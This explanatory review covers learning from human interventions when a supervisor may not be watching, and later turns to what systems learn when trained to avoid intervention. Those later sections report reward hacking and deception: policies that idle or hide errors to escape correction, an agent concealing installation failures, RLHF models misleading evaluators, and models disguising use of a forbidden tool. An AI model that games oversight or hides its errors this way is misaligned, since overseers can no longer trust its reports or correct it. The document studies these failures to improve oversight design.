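The last term in the formula can come from any of the earlier models. In *MILE*, raising the effort cost to represent a half-attentive packing supervisor made the model's miss rate for the worst errors far too low. With the attention term, the designer can leave the effort cost at 2.05 and set *a* to 0.5, and the model gives the right miss rates of 55% for ordinary errors and 50% for the worst ones.

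Interventions also help to estimate a. Each one shows that the supervisor was watching, and since attention tends to come in stretches, they were probably watching shortly before and after. If a stop on one placement raises the attention probability for the next to 90%, silence after the next one leaves a 4.6% chance of an error instead of 12%.

### Why lowering beta is no substitute

In the jar example, a designer could instead lower β to about 0.28, so that one silence gives the right answer of 60%.

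| | β = 1, always watching | β = 1, watching half the time | β = 0.28, always watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence under the quick objective | 88% | 94% | 64% |
| Silence under the careful objective | 27% | 63% | 43% |
| Quick objective after silence | 77% | 60% | 60% |
| Quick objective after a stop | 14% | 14% | 39% |

The last two columns match only in the inference drawn from silence. With a β of 0.28, the model predicts that a supervisor with the quick objective will stop the arm 36% of the time, but the half-attentive supervisor stops it 6% of the time. The model also treats a stop as weak evidence, although inattention doesn't weaken the evidence from a stop. Lowering β to zero makes silence 50% likely, whereas it is certain when the supervisor is completely absent.

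Some kinds of inattention can be described as randomness. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality parameter, β. Its values differ between demonstrations that people gave unprompted and those they gave after the robot had directed their attention to features they had neglected. Someone who carries a cup without thinking about its height will carry it at more or less random heights, which a low β for height describes well. But an absent supervisor's behavior isn't random, because they always do the same thing.

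Adding more parameters of the wrong kind may not help either. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates which parts of a scene a person attends to from how they act. To test whether an ordinary reward-learning method could manage without this, the researchers simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then fitted rewards, a version of β, a rate of random choice and a discount rate, all assuming full attention. Even the best-fitting combination failed to capture the driving. The researchers had looked for a scenario where this would happen, so the result shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is.

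### Changing behaviour when nobody is watching

A robot that can detect when someone is watching can avoid the problem by not interpreting silence at all. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has one good way of putting cups away and is looking for a faster one. If it experiments when nobody is watching, it may break a lot of glass, so it should experiment only when someone can stop it.

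The attention-modified policy shaping algorithm keeps two lists for each situation, one of actions the teacher has seen and one of approved actions, meaning those that have received more positive than negative feedback. While the teacher is watching, the robot tries an unseen action half the time and an approved one the other half. While nobody is watching, it chooses only from the approved actions. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping. Silence never adds an action to the approved list, whether or not the teacher was watching.

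In simulation, a robot had to push a cup across a table to a spot on the edge without knocking it off. A simulated teacher responded to 90% of its actions when attentive and to none when inattentive. When the teacher was attentive for 20 of the 100 episodes, the robot collected 44% more reward over the whole period than with ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher was attentive half the time and to 6% when the teacher was always attentive. A study with a real robot and ten usable participants found no significant difference.

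The researchers told the algorithm when the teacher was attentive, so it never had to estimate *a*. The algorithm also ignores some evidence. If a teacher watches an action closely and lets it pass, the robot learns only that the teacher has seen the action.

*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) lets the robot ask for attention when it has no approved action for its current situation. The robot must then wait a set number of actions before asking again. In simulation, this robot collected 11% more reward than one that received attention at regular intervals, and it needed attention for about 19 actions instead of 185. Twelve people then taught a real robot to sort cups while copying out a list of words. They copied 77.5% more words when the robot asked for attention than when they had to decide for themselves when to look. The robot received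 48.5% less feedback but performed no worse.

Asking for attention would also make silence easier to interpret. If the packing supervisor has just walked over because the arm called them, a is close to 1 for the next placement, and their silence lowers the chance of an error to just above 2.5%. This depends on the supervisor coming when called, which Faulkner and colleagues assumed.

### Not seen or not wanted

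Recommender systems face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A listener who has never played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, separate these possibilities by giving each user a probability, μ, of having been exposed to each item. Users who have been exposed click or don't click according to their preferences, and the others never click. *SamWalker++* (2020) describes a version for yes-or-no choices, which gives

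P(no click) = (1 − μ) + μ × P(no click if exposed)

This is the corrected likelihood with exposure in place of attention. The algebra is the same even though a click signals approval and an intervention signals disapproval.

Exposure models also apply Bayes' rule in the other direction, to estimate from a missing click whether the user ever saw the item. For a supervisor, this becomes

P(watching, given silence) = a × P(silence if watching) / P(silence)

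Suppose a is 0.5 and the arm makes a placement that other evidence shows is clearly bad. A watching supervisor would let it pass 10% of the time, so silence lowers the chance that they were watching from 50% to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. After a good placement, the chance stays close to 50%. A surprising silence is therefore mostly explained by the supervisor's absence, and the model gives it little weight as approval.

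Liang and colleagues' algorithm estimated that a listener who had played only songs by Radiohead and Interpol had probably not come across the other Radiohead songs in the collection. It therefore treated the missing plays as weaker evidence of dislike.

The algorithm alternates between estimating preferences and estimating exposure, much as I-SABL alternates between estimating the right actions and estimating the trainer's habits. This has a drawback for supervision, because the algorithm can discount a silence only if that silence conflicts with something the system has already learned. If the arm has no other evidence that an item is fragile, the algorithm gives silence after a rough placement as much weight as any other silence.

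Liang and colleagues found only small differences between their model and a simpler method that gives every missing click the same low weight. With their model, recall, a measure of how many held-out items appeared among a user's top 20 recommendations, rose from 19.5% to 20.1% for songs and from 12.8% to 13.9% for bookmarked papers, but fell from 12.2% to 11.8% for visits to venues. A designer with no information about attention might therefore lose little by giving every silence the same reduced weight.

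Researchers are more likely to come across papers in their own field, and recall for bookmarks rose further, to 14.4%, when the model used the papers' topics to predict exposure. Similarly, a designer could predict a supervisor's attention from how many arms they oversee or how far away they are standing. A good predictor affects attention but not the error rate. A rush of deliveries, which may affect both, would be a poor one.

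Liang and colleagues also found that performance was highly sensitive to the value of μ when they fixed it in advance. A designer who guesses a should therefore try several values and check how much the conclusions change.

### Missing feedback is not a score of zero

Many reinforcement learning methods assign a number to missing feedback. RLIF gives a reward of 0 to every step that doesn't immediately lead to an intervention. If the packing supervisor watches half the time, bad placements receive an average of −0.45 instead of −0.90, so they look half as bad as they are.

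Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by separating the reward an action earns from the reward the agent observes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consisting of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations. The monitored version adds a monitor, a second process that controls whether the agent observes each reward. If the monitor hides a reward, the agent receives a marker meaning "unobserved", but the reward still counts towards the total the agent is meant to maximise.

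Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner would have objected if they had been home, and the spill is just as bad without them. If the water dries before they return, the robot never gets feedback about it. A robot that treats missing feedback as a sign that all actions are equally good could learn to spill water whenever it is alone. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly notes that when a supervisor leaves, the rewards are no longer visible but the task hasn't changed.

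An agent can estimate an unobserved reward from occasions when somebody was watching. For the packing arm, the average for bad placements would return to −0.90. But the agent must first have tried the action in front of someone, which may take deliberate effort.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how an agent can fail to make that effort. The agent starts in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods are optimistic: they assume an untested option is good until experience shows otherwise. An optimistic agent never presses the button, because it assumes both coins are valuable and pressing would only add the penalty. It keeps taking the nearer coin and never finds out that the other is worth more.

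Their own method makes the agent keep going back to whatever it has tried least, including pressing the button. They prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy. For a packing arm, pressing the button would mean calling the supervisor over to watch an unfamiliar placement, even though this interrupts them.

The proof assumes that every reward is observable in at least some circumstances and that the monitor is truthful, meaning it either shows the real reward or marks it as unobserved. A normal supervision log breaks the second assumption because it records "no intervention" both when the supervisor is away and when an attentive supervisor sees a good action. The agent therefore needs another way to find out when it was unwatched before monitored processes can help.

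The first assumption fails for errors the supervisor can never recognise. For such cases, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* proves convergence to a minimax-optimal policy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Mohammedalamen, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, also has agents act cautiously when rewards are unobservable, so that they don't overgeneralise from observed rewards.

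### Supervisors who notice late

A distracted supervisor may still intervene, but later than an attentive one would. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model a supervisor who adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for a distracted supervisor than for a focused one. The supervisor then reports how late they were on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake by the robot to a crash they could no longer prevent.

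The method uses these reports to select which stretches of driving to compare. It ranks a stretch that led to an intervention as worse than a silent one only if the supervisor's threshold for intervening was at least as high during the stretch with the intervention. Suppose a focused supervisor stops a slight drift, and later, while distracted, lets a dangerous swerve pass. A method that ignored the supervisor's state would rank the drift as worse than the swerve, but this method does not compare them.

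People supervised simulated cars in three traffic environments. On a busy highway, the policy trained with this method crashed or broke the driving limits in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for EIL. Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's failure to its assumption that driving is good when nobody intervenes, which is wrong when interventions come late. The differences were smaller elsewhere, at 24% against 30% for EIL on a roundabout and 40% against 44% at an intersection.

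The reports have to be fairly accurate. When the researchers replaced them with the thresholds they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. Supervisors also can't report an error they never noticed, so the researchers added runs that nobody had supervised and gave the highest delay rating to any that ended in failure. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%. This works for errors with visible consequences, such as a crash, but would miss a jar that breaks inside a closed box.

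### Why silence alone can't reveal attention

The corrected likelihood needs a value for a, and a record of silences and interventions usually can't supply it. The share of actions that draw an intervention is

intervention rate = a × [d × base rate + f × (1 − base rate)]

The equation has four unknowns on its right-hand side, and the log provides only the single number on the left. Even if false alarms are so rare that f is effectively zero, we can recover only the product base rate × a × d. That is why an interruption rate of 9% fitted both a reliable, well-supervised coding agent and an unreliable one that was mostly unwatched.

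Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version of this for people who choose between two options. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of its odds) are

log odds = default + attention × difference in value

The default is the person's tendency to choose one option regardless of its value. A supervisor can either let the arm continue or stop it, and the default favours letting it continue. Low attention combined with a strong default makes silence almost certain, which a low β alone does not, so the model can represent an absent supervisor.

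But choices reveal only the total on the right-hand side. The half-attentive packing supervisor is silent after 55% of bad placements, which gives log odds of 0.2. That figure fits a supervisor who doesn't mind bad placements (a default of 0.2 and no difference in value) as well as one who minds a lot but has a strong tendency to do nothing (a default of 2.4, attention of 1 and a difference of −2.2). Xing shows that for any set of values and any level of attention, some default will fit the data. A larger model or more choices of the same kind can't settle which combination is right.

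Methods such as I-SABL and exposure models get around this by assuming, for example, that a trainer's habits are the same in every situation or that a few underlying tastes explain each listener's choices. Their estimates of attention or habit are only as accurate as those assumptions.

### Signals from outside the record

A designer needs evidence beyond the absence of correction to tell whether a supervisor was watching. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (how well people think they are supervising), behavioural oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether they deal with the errors). Self-reports measure perceived oversight, while gaze and input activity measure behavioural oversight. None of these measures directly shows how many errors get through.

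Gaze measurements are useful even if they are imperfect. Suppose the packing supervisor watches half the time, and a camera detects whether they are watching with 90% accuracy. When the camera indicates that they are watching, silence lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 4.6%. When it indicates that they are not, silence lowers the chance only to 19%. Without the camera, silence would lower it to 12% in every case. These figures are a best case because they assume that a supervisor who is looking at the arm is paying attention to it.

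Input activity is better evidence that someone isn't watching than that they are. If someone is typing in another program, they probably aren't checking the agent's work. An idle keyboard doesn't mean much, as the programmers who resolved hidden errors showed.

Facial reactions and other actions can reveal disapproval that a person doesn't express directly. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) gives the example of someone making a pizza with a robot that hands over the cheese too early. The person may not bother to press the "bad job" button, but might roll their eyes and put an ingredient aside. In Candon's earlier work, nonverbal behaviour improved predictions of people's preferences. But its meaning varies between people and situations, so a designer would have to calibrate how the robot interprets it for each supervisor.

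**Acknowledgements** replace silence with an explicit response, but they don't guarantee attention, as when the professional testers approved a dangerous command. People also tend to give explicit feedback less often as an interaction goes on, although Candon found that reminders made them respond more often and more quickly.

An acknowledgement has a response time, which silence doesn't. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), whereas its response time contained 0.035 bits. That is still very little, and judging a bar is much simpler than judging an agent's work. Response times are probably most useful for showing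 that someone wasn't paying attention, for instance when they approve a page of code in half a second.

Reviewing a random sample of silent actions later gives a direct estimate of how many are wrong, so the designer doesn't need to know a, d or the base rate. If a reviewer checks 100 silent actions and finds eight errors, the best estimate is that 8% of silent actions are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. But reviewers miss errors too, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs doesn't reliably catch its errors. If reviewers find only 80% of errors, and they find eight in 100 actions, there are probably about ten.

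A reviewer can also estimate the share of errors the supervisor catches by checking a sample of all actions, without being told which ones the supervisor stopped. If the reviewer finds 16 errors and the supervisor had stopped 9 of them, the estimated catch rate is about 56%. This estimate will be too high if the same errors are hard for both people to recognise, because the reviewer will also miss errors that the supervisor missed.

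### Planted errors

A planted error is a known, harmless mistake that a designer inserts to see whether the supervisor catches it. Airports use the same idea to test the security officers who examine X-ray images of baggage. Real weapons are rare, so software adds prerecorded images of guns, knives or bombs to some of the X-rays. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that airports use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats.

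Suppose a designer plants 20 errors in an agent's work and the supervisor catches 11, a catch rate of 55%. The supervisor intervenes on 9% of the agent's other actions, almost never by mistake. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then

base rate = intervention rate / catch rate = 0.09 / 0.55 = 16%

About 164 of every 1,000 actions are therefore errors, of which the supervisor stops 90 and misses 74. Those 74 are among the 910 actions that drew no intervention, so about 8% of those actions are errors, not zero as a designer would assume by taking silence as proof of approval.

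False alarms make a small difference. If the supervisor also stopped 1% of good actions, the base rate of errors would be 15%, and about 7% of the actions that weren't stopped would contain an error.

However, twenty planted errors leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method on the assumption that the 9% intervention rate is exact.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | All actions that are wrong | Silent actions that are wrong |
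|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 34–74% | 12–26% | 3–19% |
| 110 of 200 | 48–62% | 15–19% | 6–11% |

With 20 planted errors, the designer can't tell whether one in 30 silent actions is wrong or one in five. Reviewing 100 silent actions gives a somewhat narrower range, but takes more of a reviewer's time.

The share of planted errors that the supervisor catches measures a × d, the chance that they are watching times the chance that they recognize an error when they are. This is enough to estimate how many errors get through. To separate attention from recognition, the designer can plant some errors so obvious that anyone watching would stop them. If the supervisor catches 60% of these and 30% of more realistic ones, a is about 60%, and d for the realistic errors is about 50%. Low attention calls for fewer distractions, and poor recognition calls for better information or training.

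The method gives misleading results if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. If the supervisor catches 55% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the true base rate is 30%, and 23% of silent actions are wrong instead of 8%. Software can accidentally make planted errors conspicuous. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the artificial threat images used at airports sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. Designers can also overlook some kinds of error. For example, a designer who doesn't know that an item is fragile won't think to plant a rough placement. Reusing real errors that reviewers found earlier can reduce these problems, but it still excludes the kinds that nobody has found.

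Planting errors can also change how closely people watch. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were much better at resolving a hidden error straight after a visible one. If an obvious planted error has the same effect, a second one planted soon afterwards will overstate the catch rate for ordinary work. Designers should space planted errors out and distribute them randomly over busy and quiet periods. Extra vigilance is welcome, but a catch rate measured under it won't apply to earlier records or to work after the planting stops.

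Finally, the designer has to remove the planted errors from both the intervention count and the training data. Otherwise, a method that treats silence as approval will learn from the nine errors the supervisor missed.

### What each method models

The table compares how the main methods handle four reasons for silence besides approval: the effort of intervening, a habit of withholding certain feedback, slow reactions and inattention. None of the methods models all four. The corrected likelihood lets a designer add an attention term to a model of effort or habit, but each added term needs its own evidence, because any of these reasons could produce the same silence.

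| Method | Effort | Habit | Delay | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-rational choice (Jeon and colleagues) | If included in the reward | No | No | No |
| EIL (Spencer and colleagues) | No | No | Fixed window | No |
| RLIF (Luo and colleagues) | No | No | Passes the penalty back to earlier steps | No |
| *MILE* | Yes | No | No | Only as extra effort |
| Progress rule (*Q-OIL*) | No | No | Waits for a stall | Only as an average |
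| I-SABL (Loftin and colleagues) | Only as habit | Yes | No | Only if constant |
| Learning from delayed interventions (Zhu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, from reports | Only as delay |
| Attention-modified policy shaping (Kessler Faulkner and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, if known |
| Exposure models (Liang and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, estimated as exposure |
| Monitored Markov decision processes (Parisi and colleagues) | Can include the cost of monitoring | No | No | Yes, if missing feedback is marked |
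| Attention-limited choice (Xing) | No | Yes, as a default | No | Yes, but not separable from value |

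## What a system learns when it is trained to avoid intervention

A designer could adjust the data for every time the human wasn't paying attention and still train the wrong behaviour. RLIF penalises the step before each intervention, which trains a system to avoid interventions. A packing arm will avoid every intervention if it never picks anything up. A system can also avoid interventions by making its errors harder to notice.

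### Many policies draw no intervention

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies make each policy a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The intervention rate is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the chance that the supervisor intervenes on that action. This sum is lowest on one face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. Avoiding interventions pushes the policy onto this minimal-intervention face but doesn't determine where on the face it ends up.

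Suppose the packing arm can do three things with each item: pack it carefully (worth +1), pack it roughly (worth −1), or hold it and wait (worth 0). A policy is a mix of the three, so the possible policies form a triangle with one option at each corner. If the supervisor stops only rough packing, the policies that draw no intervention lie along the edge between careful packing and waiting, which includes both packing every item carefully and packing nothing.

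The less informative the supervisor's interventions are, the more the true reward can vary between policies on the face. Here the largest difference is 1. If the supervisor also stopped the arm for waiting, only the careful corner would remain and the difference would be zero, so avoiding interventions would be enough. If the supervisor never intervened, the face would be the whole triangle and the difference would be 2. A designer can rarely calculate this difference, because it depends on the true reward, which they are trying to find out.

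Random inattention doesn't change which policies draw the fewest interventions. If the supervisor looks away half the time, for example, every intervention probability halves. But if the supervisor never recognises a particular error, more policies tie for the fewest interventions, because those that make only that error also draw none.

A small spread is reassuring only if the face contains a good policy. The packing supervisor needlessly stops 2% of acceptable placements. If the supervisor never stops a waiting arm, waiting draws fewer interventions than careful packing, and the face shrinks to the corner where the arm always waits. The spread is then zero, even though the arm packs nothing.

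Pronovost and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor, a simple program, stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Its policies also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect if the interventions didn't determine which policy to learn. In a running task, RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

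*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes something like this in a commercial product. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses, and part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less, and changed the reward.

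Their usual measures might not have shown the problem. In a test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the persistence of the model's edits in users' code rose by 2.28%. If persistence is measured as a share of the edits made, a model that attempted only easy edits could also improve on both measures.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Interventions rule out some policies, so the designer needs another way to choose among the rest. RLIF favours variety, which in the triangle means packing half the items carefully and waiting with the other half. Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which instead stays close to a prior policy, the one the system had before this training. RIFT minimises

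interventions + ω × divergence from the prior policy

Here ω sets how strongly the prior holds the new policy back. For a single decision, the best solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ prior probability × exp(−chance of intervention / ω)

Suppose the prior packs 60% of items carefully, packs 30% roughly, and waits with 10%. If the supervisor always stops rough packing and ω is very small, rough packing disappears and the ratio of careful packing to waiting stays the same, so the arm packs 86% of items carefully. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 for RLIF. But if the prior had packed only 20% carefully and waited with 50%, an arm trained with RIFT would pack 29% carefully and do worse than one trained with RLIF.

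Pronovost and colleagues prove that the solution to RIFT's objective never draws more interventions than the prior did, but this guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the work. They also prove that whenever the face contains policies that behave differently, any rule for choosing among them will, under some true reward, pick a policy that is not the best one available. In one test, a prior that had learned only from interventions succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

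With a more informative prior, RIFT learned to land under the supervisor that had led RLIF to avoid the ground. Under a stricter version of that supervisor, which sometimes stopped even an expert's landings, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Under a supervisor that reacted only to horizontal motion, some of RIFT's landers crashed, because no intervention had penalised hitting the ground hard.

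The priors came from demonstrations by a policy trained on the true reward. Much of RIFT's information about landing therefore came from those demonstrations, and a designer without such demonstrations can't expect the same results.

### Late, missed and needless stops

Pronovost and colleagues also tested what happens when the supervisor is unreliable. The supervisor was a program that stopped the system when its action was clearly worse than the best one.

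| | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops arrive on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops arrive 12 steps late | 44% | 99% |
| Stops arrive 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 60% of the steps that call for a stop | 56% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Needless stops in 60% of runs | 56% | 95% |
| Needless stops in 95% of runs | 38% | 85% |
| Needless stops in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

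Most of the RLIF figures have margins of error of about 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences between its rows are weak evidence. Long delays clearly hurt RLIF's performance because it has to infer which earlier action led to the stop, whereas RIFT could still use the prior.

The results for missed stops look better than they would for many real supervisors, because the simulated supervisor had a new chance to react at every step. Even with a 95% chance of missing each step, it has a 64% chance of stopping a run in which the bad behaviour lasts for 20 steps. The test therefore covers scattered lapses, but not a supervisor who leaves for an hour or can't recognise the error.

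Needless stops harmed RIFT more because each one ended the run, so the system never learned what would have happened next. They were also equally likely at every step, whatever the system was doing, while the packing supervisor's needless stops affect only a working arm. With that supervisor's rates (90% and 2%) and the first prior, the formula gives 83% careful packing when ω is 0.1, 45% when it is 0.01 and almost none when it is 0.001. A designer who trusts the interventions too much will end up with an arm that waits. In the paper's tests, RIFT did nearly as well as it could over a ten- to hundredfold range of ω.

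The study used only simulated supervisors so that the researchers could control how informative the interventions were. It left tests with people to future work.

They also found that a system can learn to avoid interventions just from how the software records them. Suppose the arm can expect future rewards worth 10, with a discount of 0.99 per step. A step without an intervention scores 9.9. If the supervisor stops the arm and the software treats the stop as the end of all future reward, the step scores −1, which is 10.9 lower. If the software treats the stop as a break in the recording, the step scores −1 + 9.9 = 8.9, which is lower only by the intended penalty of 1. When the researchers removed the penalty but kept treating each stop as the end, the policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

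### The incentive to go unnoticed

A system can reduce interventions by making fewer errors or by making errors that the supervisor is less likely to catch. Training that rewards the absence of intervention reinforces both.

Suppose the packing arm loses 1 point each time the supervisor stops it and gains 0.1 for the time it saves by packing carelessly. Careless packing in full view scores 0.1 − 0.90 = −0.80 on average, and careful packing scores −0.02. If the arm happens to turn the open side of the box away, so that the supervisor catches only 5% of careless placements, careless packing scores 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05, and training will favour it. The arm can learn this without any concept of a supervisor, as long as it tries the movement by chance a few times.

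*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging it from a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Lang and colleagues, whose evaluators compare partly seen recordings, analyse this kind of mistake mathematically. An evaluator who sees no error message has to guess what happened, much like a designer who sees no intervention. Each course of events has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the evaluator expects it to be worth after seeing part of it. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

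apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher apparent value and causes more overestimation, and overjustification if it has a lower true value but causes less underestimation. Reducing underestimation is harmless in itself, since it gives people a more accurate picture, but overjustification is harmful because the system gives up true value to do it.

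Training selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, the equation implies that its value is overestimated more, underestimated less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy must therefore show deceptive inflation or overjustification, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

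### An installation with an empty log

In one software-installation example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth +1, and can then try to install CUDA, software that runs calculations on graphics chips. The total is +11 if the second installation works and −4 if it fails. The agent can also hide any error messages, which lowers the total for a failure to −5. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped there.

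Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the driver in the log thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. The evaluator values that log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

In the last two columns of the table, the installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure.

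| | True value, even odds | Apparent value, even odds | True value, poor odds | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the CUDA installation is as likely to fail as to succeed, the agent should attempt it and log any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator, so training favours that instead, which is called deceptive inflation. Training would stop favouring it only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log showing only the driver conceals a failure.

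When the next installation is likely to fail, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious evaluator penalises stopping so heavily that training favours an openly logged installation that fails nine times out of ten. This overjustification lowers the true value by 3.5. Telling evaluators to distrust an empty log would therefore not be enough on its own, because too much distrust trains the agent to do unnecessary work.

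### Evidence from language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a second model that predicts people's judgements. The researchers applied it to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

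Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness hardly changed. In one version of the experiment, among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Acceptance of incorrect programs rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model learned to invent or select supporting evidence, while the programming model produced less readable code with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

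In the packing example's terms, training lowered the detection probability from 59% to 35%. For a supervisor with a 2% false-alarm probability and a 20% base rate of errors, the chance of an error after approval would rise from 9% to 14%. A designer who measures the detection probability with planted errors and then trains the system to win approval will need to measure it again afterward. The models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

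Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, gave three small language models a search task that included a forbidden tool for looking up the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training raised the models' use of the tool from less than 1% of cases to almost all of them. The trained models presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search in 5 to 15% of cases, so most of the rule-breaking was not disguised.

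Adding a fixed monitor that penalised deception had mixed effects. One model kept using the tool in almost every case, and its disguised use rose from 7% to 24%. Another also kept using the tool, but its disguised use fell from 15% to almost nothing. The third used the tool in 37% of cases, down from all of them.

Training didn't increase deception in every case. For a role-playing task, Li and colleagues report final deception rates of 93%, 77% and 31%, the last down from 69% before training. These results contradict their statement that training drove the rate to nearly 100% in all tasks.

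Composer also learned to call software tools incorrectly on tasks where it was likely to fail. Its developers originally discarded any example containing such a call, so the model avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. A packing log that omits jammed or incomplete runs could create the same incentive.

### What each remedy requires

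RIFT requires a prior policy that is good at the task for some reason other than avoiding interventions. RIFT can limit how far a system drifts towards useless or hidden behaviour, but it keeps any unnoticed errors the prior makes. Suppose the prior's rough packing is hidden for 5% of items and visible for 25%. Once training removes the visible rough packing, the hidden kind grows to 6.7% of items.

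An independent task reward can discourage both waiting and hiding. Suppose the arm earns a small reward for every item that arrives intact, and carelessly packed items never do. A reward above 0.02 makes careful packing better than waiting, and one above 0.07 makes it better than careless packing behind a turned box. But the reward must reflect information that the supervisor lacks. Wen and colleagues scored programs automatically, but they used the two simplest available tests because people tended to write simple tests themselves, so the score missed much of what people would miss.

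A system with a reliable task reward can use interventions to guide its learning without being trained to minimise them. *Q-OIL* treats interventions as bonuses that encourage the robot to explore, and prevents those bonuses from spreading to situations where nobody intervened. This is meant to help the robot learn quickly from people's corrections without letting poor corrections limit its final performance.

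If no such reward exists, the designer can model what the person saw and believed. In the robot-hand example, approval would then count in favour of grasping the ball, which is what the person thought they were approving. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy, and it fixed three. It failed in the installation example with even odds, where the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages are hidden, so how much the evaluator minds the hiding can't be inferred from their choices. With poor odds, the agent correctly stopped after installing the driver, but Lang and colleagues consider this luck because the reward was still uncertain given the evaluator's choices.

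Lang and Forré work out when that uncertainty disappears. They describe a person's belief as a list of features, such as "the box is closed" and "the jar is intact", and assume the person adds up the value of each. If the supervisor sees only closed boxes and assumes every jar inside is intact, their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two features. A combined value of 5 could mean an intact jar is worth 4 or nothing. Showing the supervisor an intact jar in an open box would separate the two. In general, the observations have to produce enough different beliefs to cover all the combinations of features that could occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

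Making the behaviour easier to observe requires less theory. A camera inside the box or a log that the agent can't edit would make hiding less rewarding, but someone has to examine the extra evidence. Li and colleagues gave that job to a second model, which read the full record and trained alongside the agent. The agents almost stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 38 to 47% of questions correctly without it. Better visibility won't remove overjustification if people still penalise anything they can't explain.

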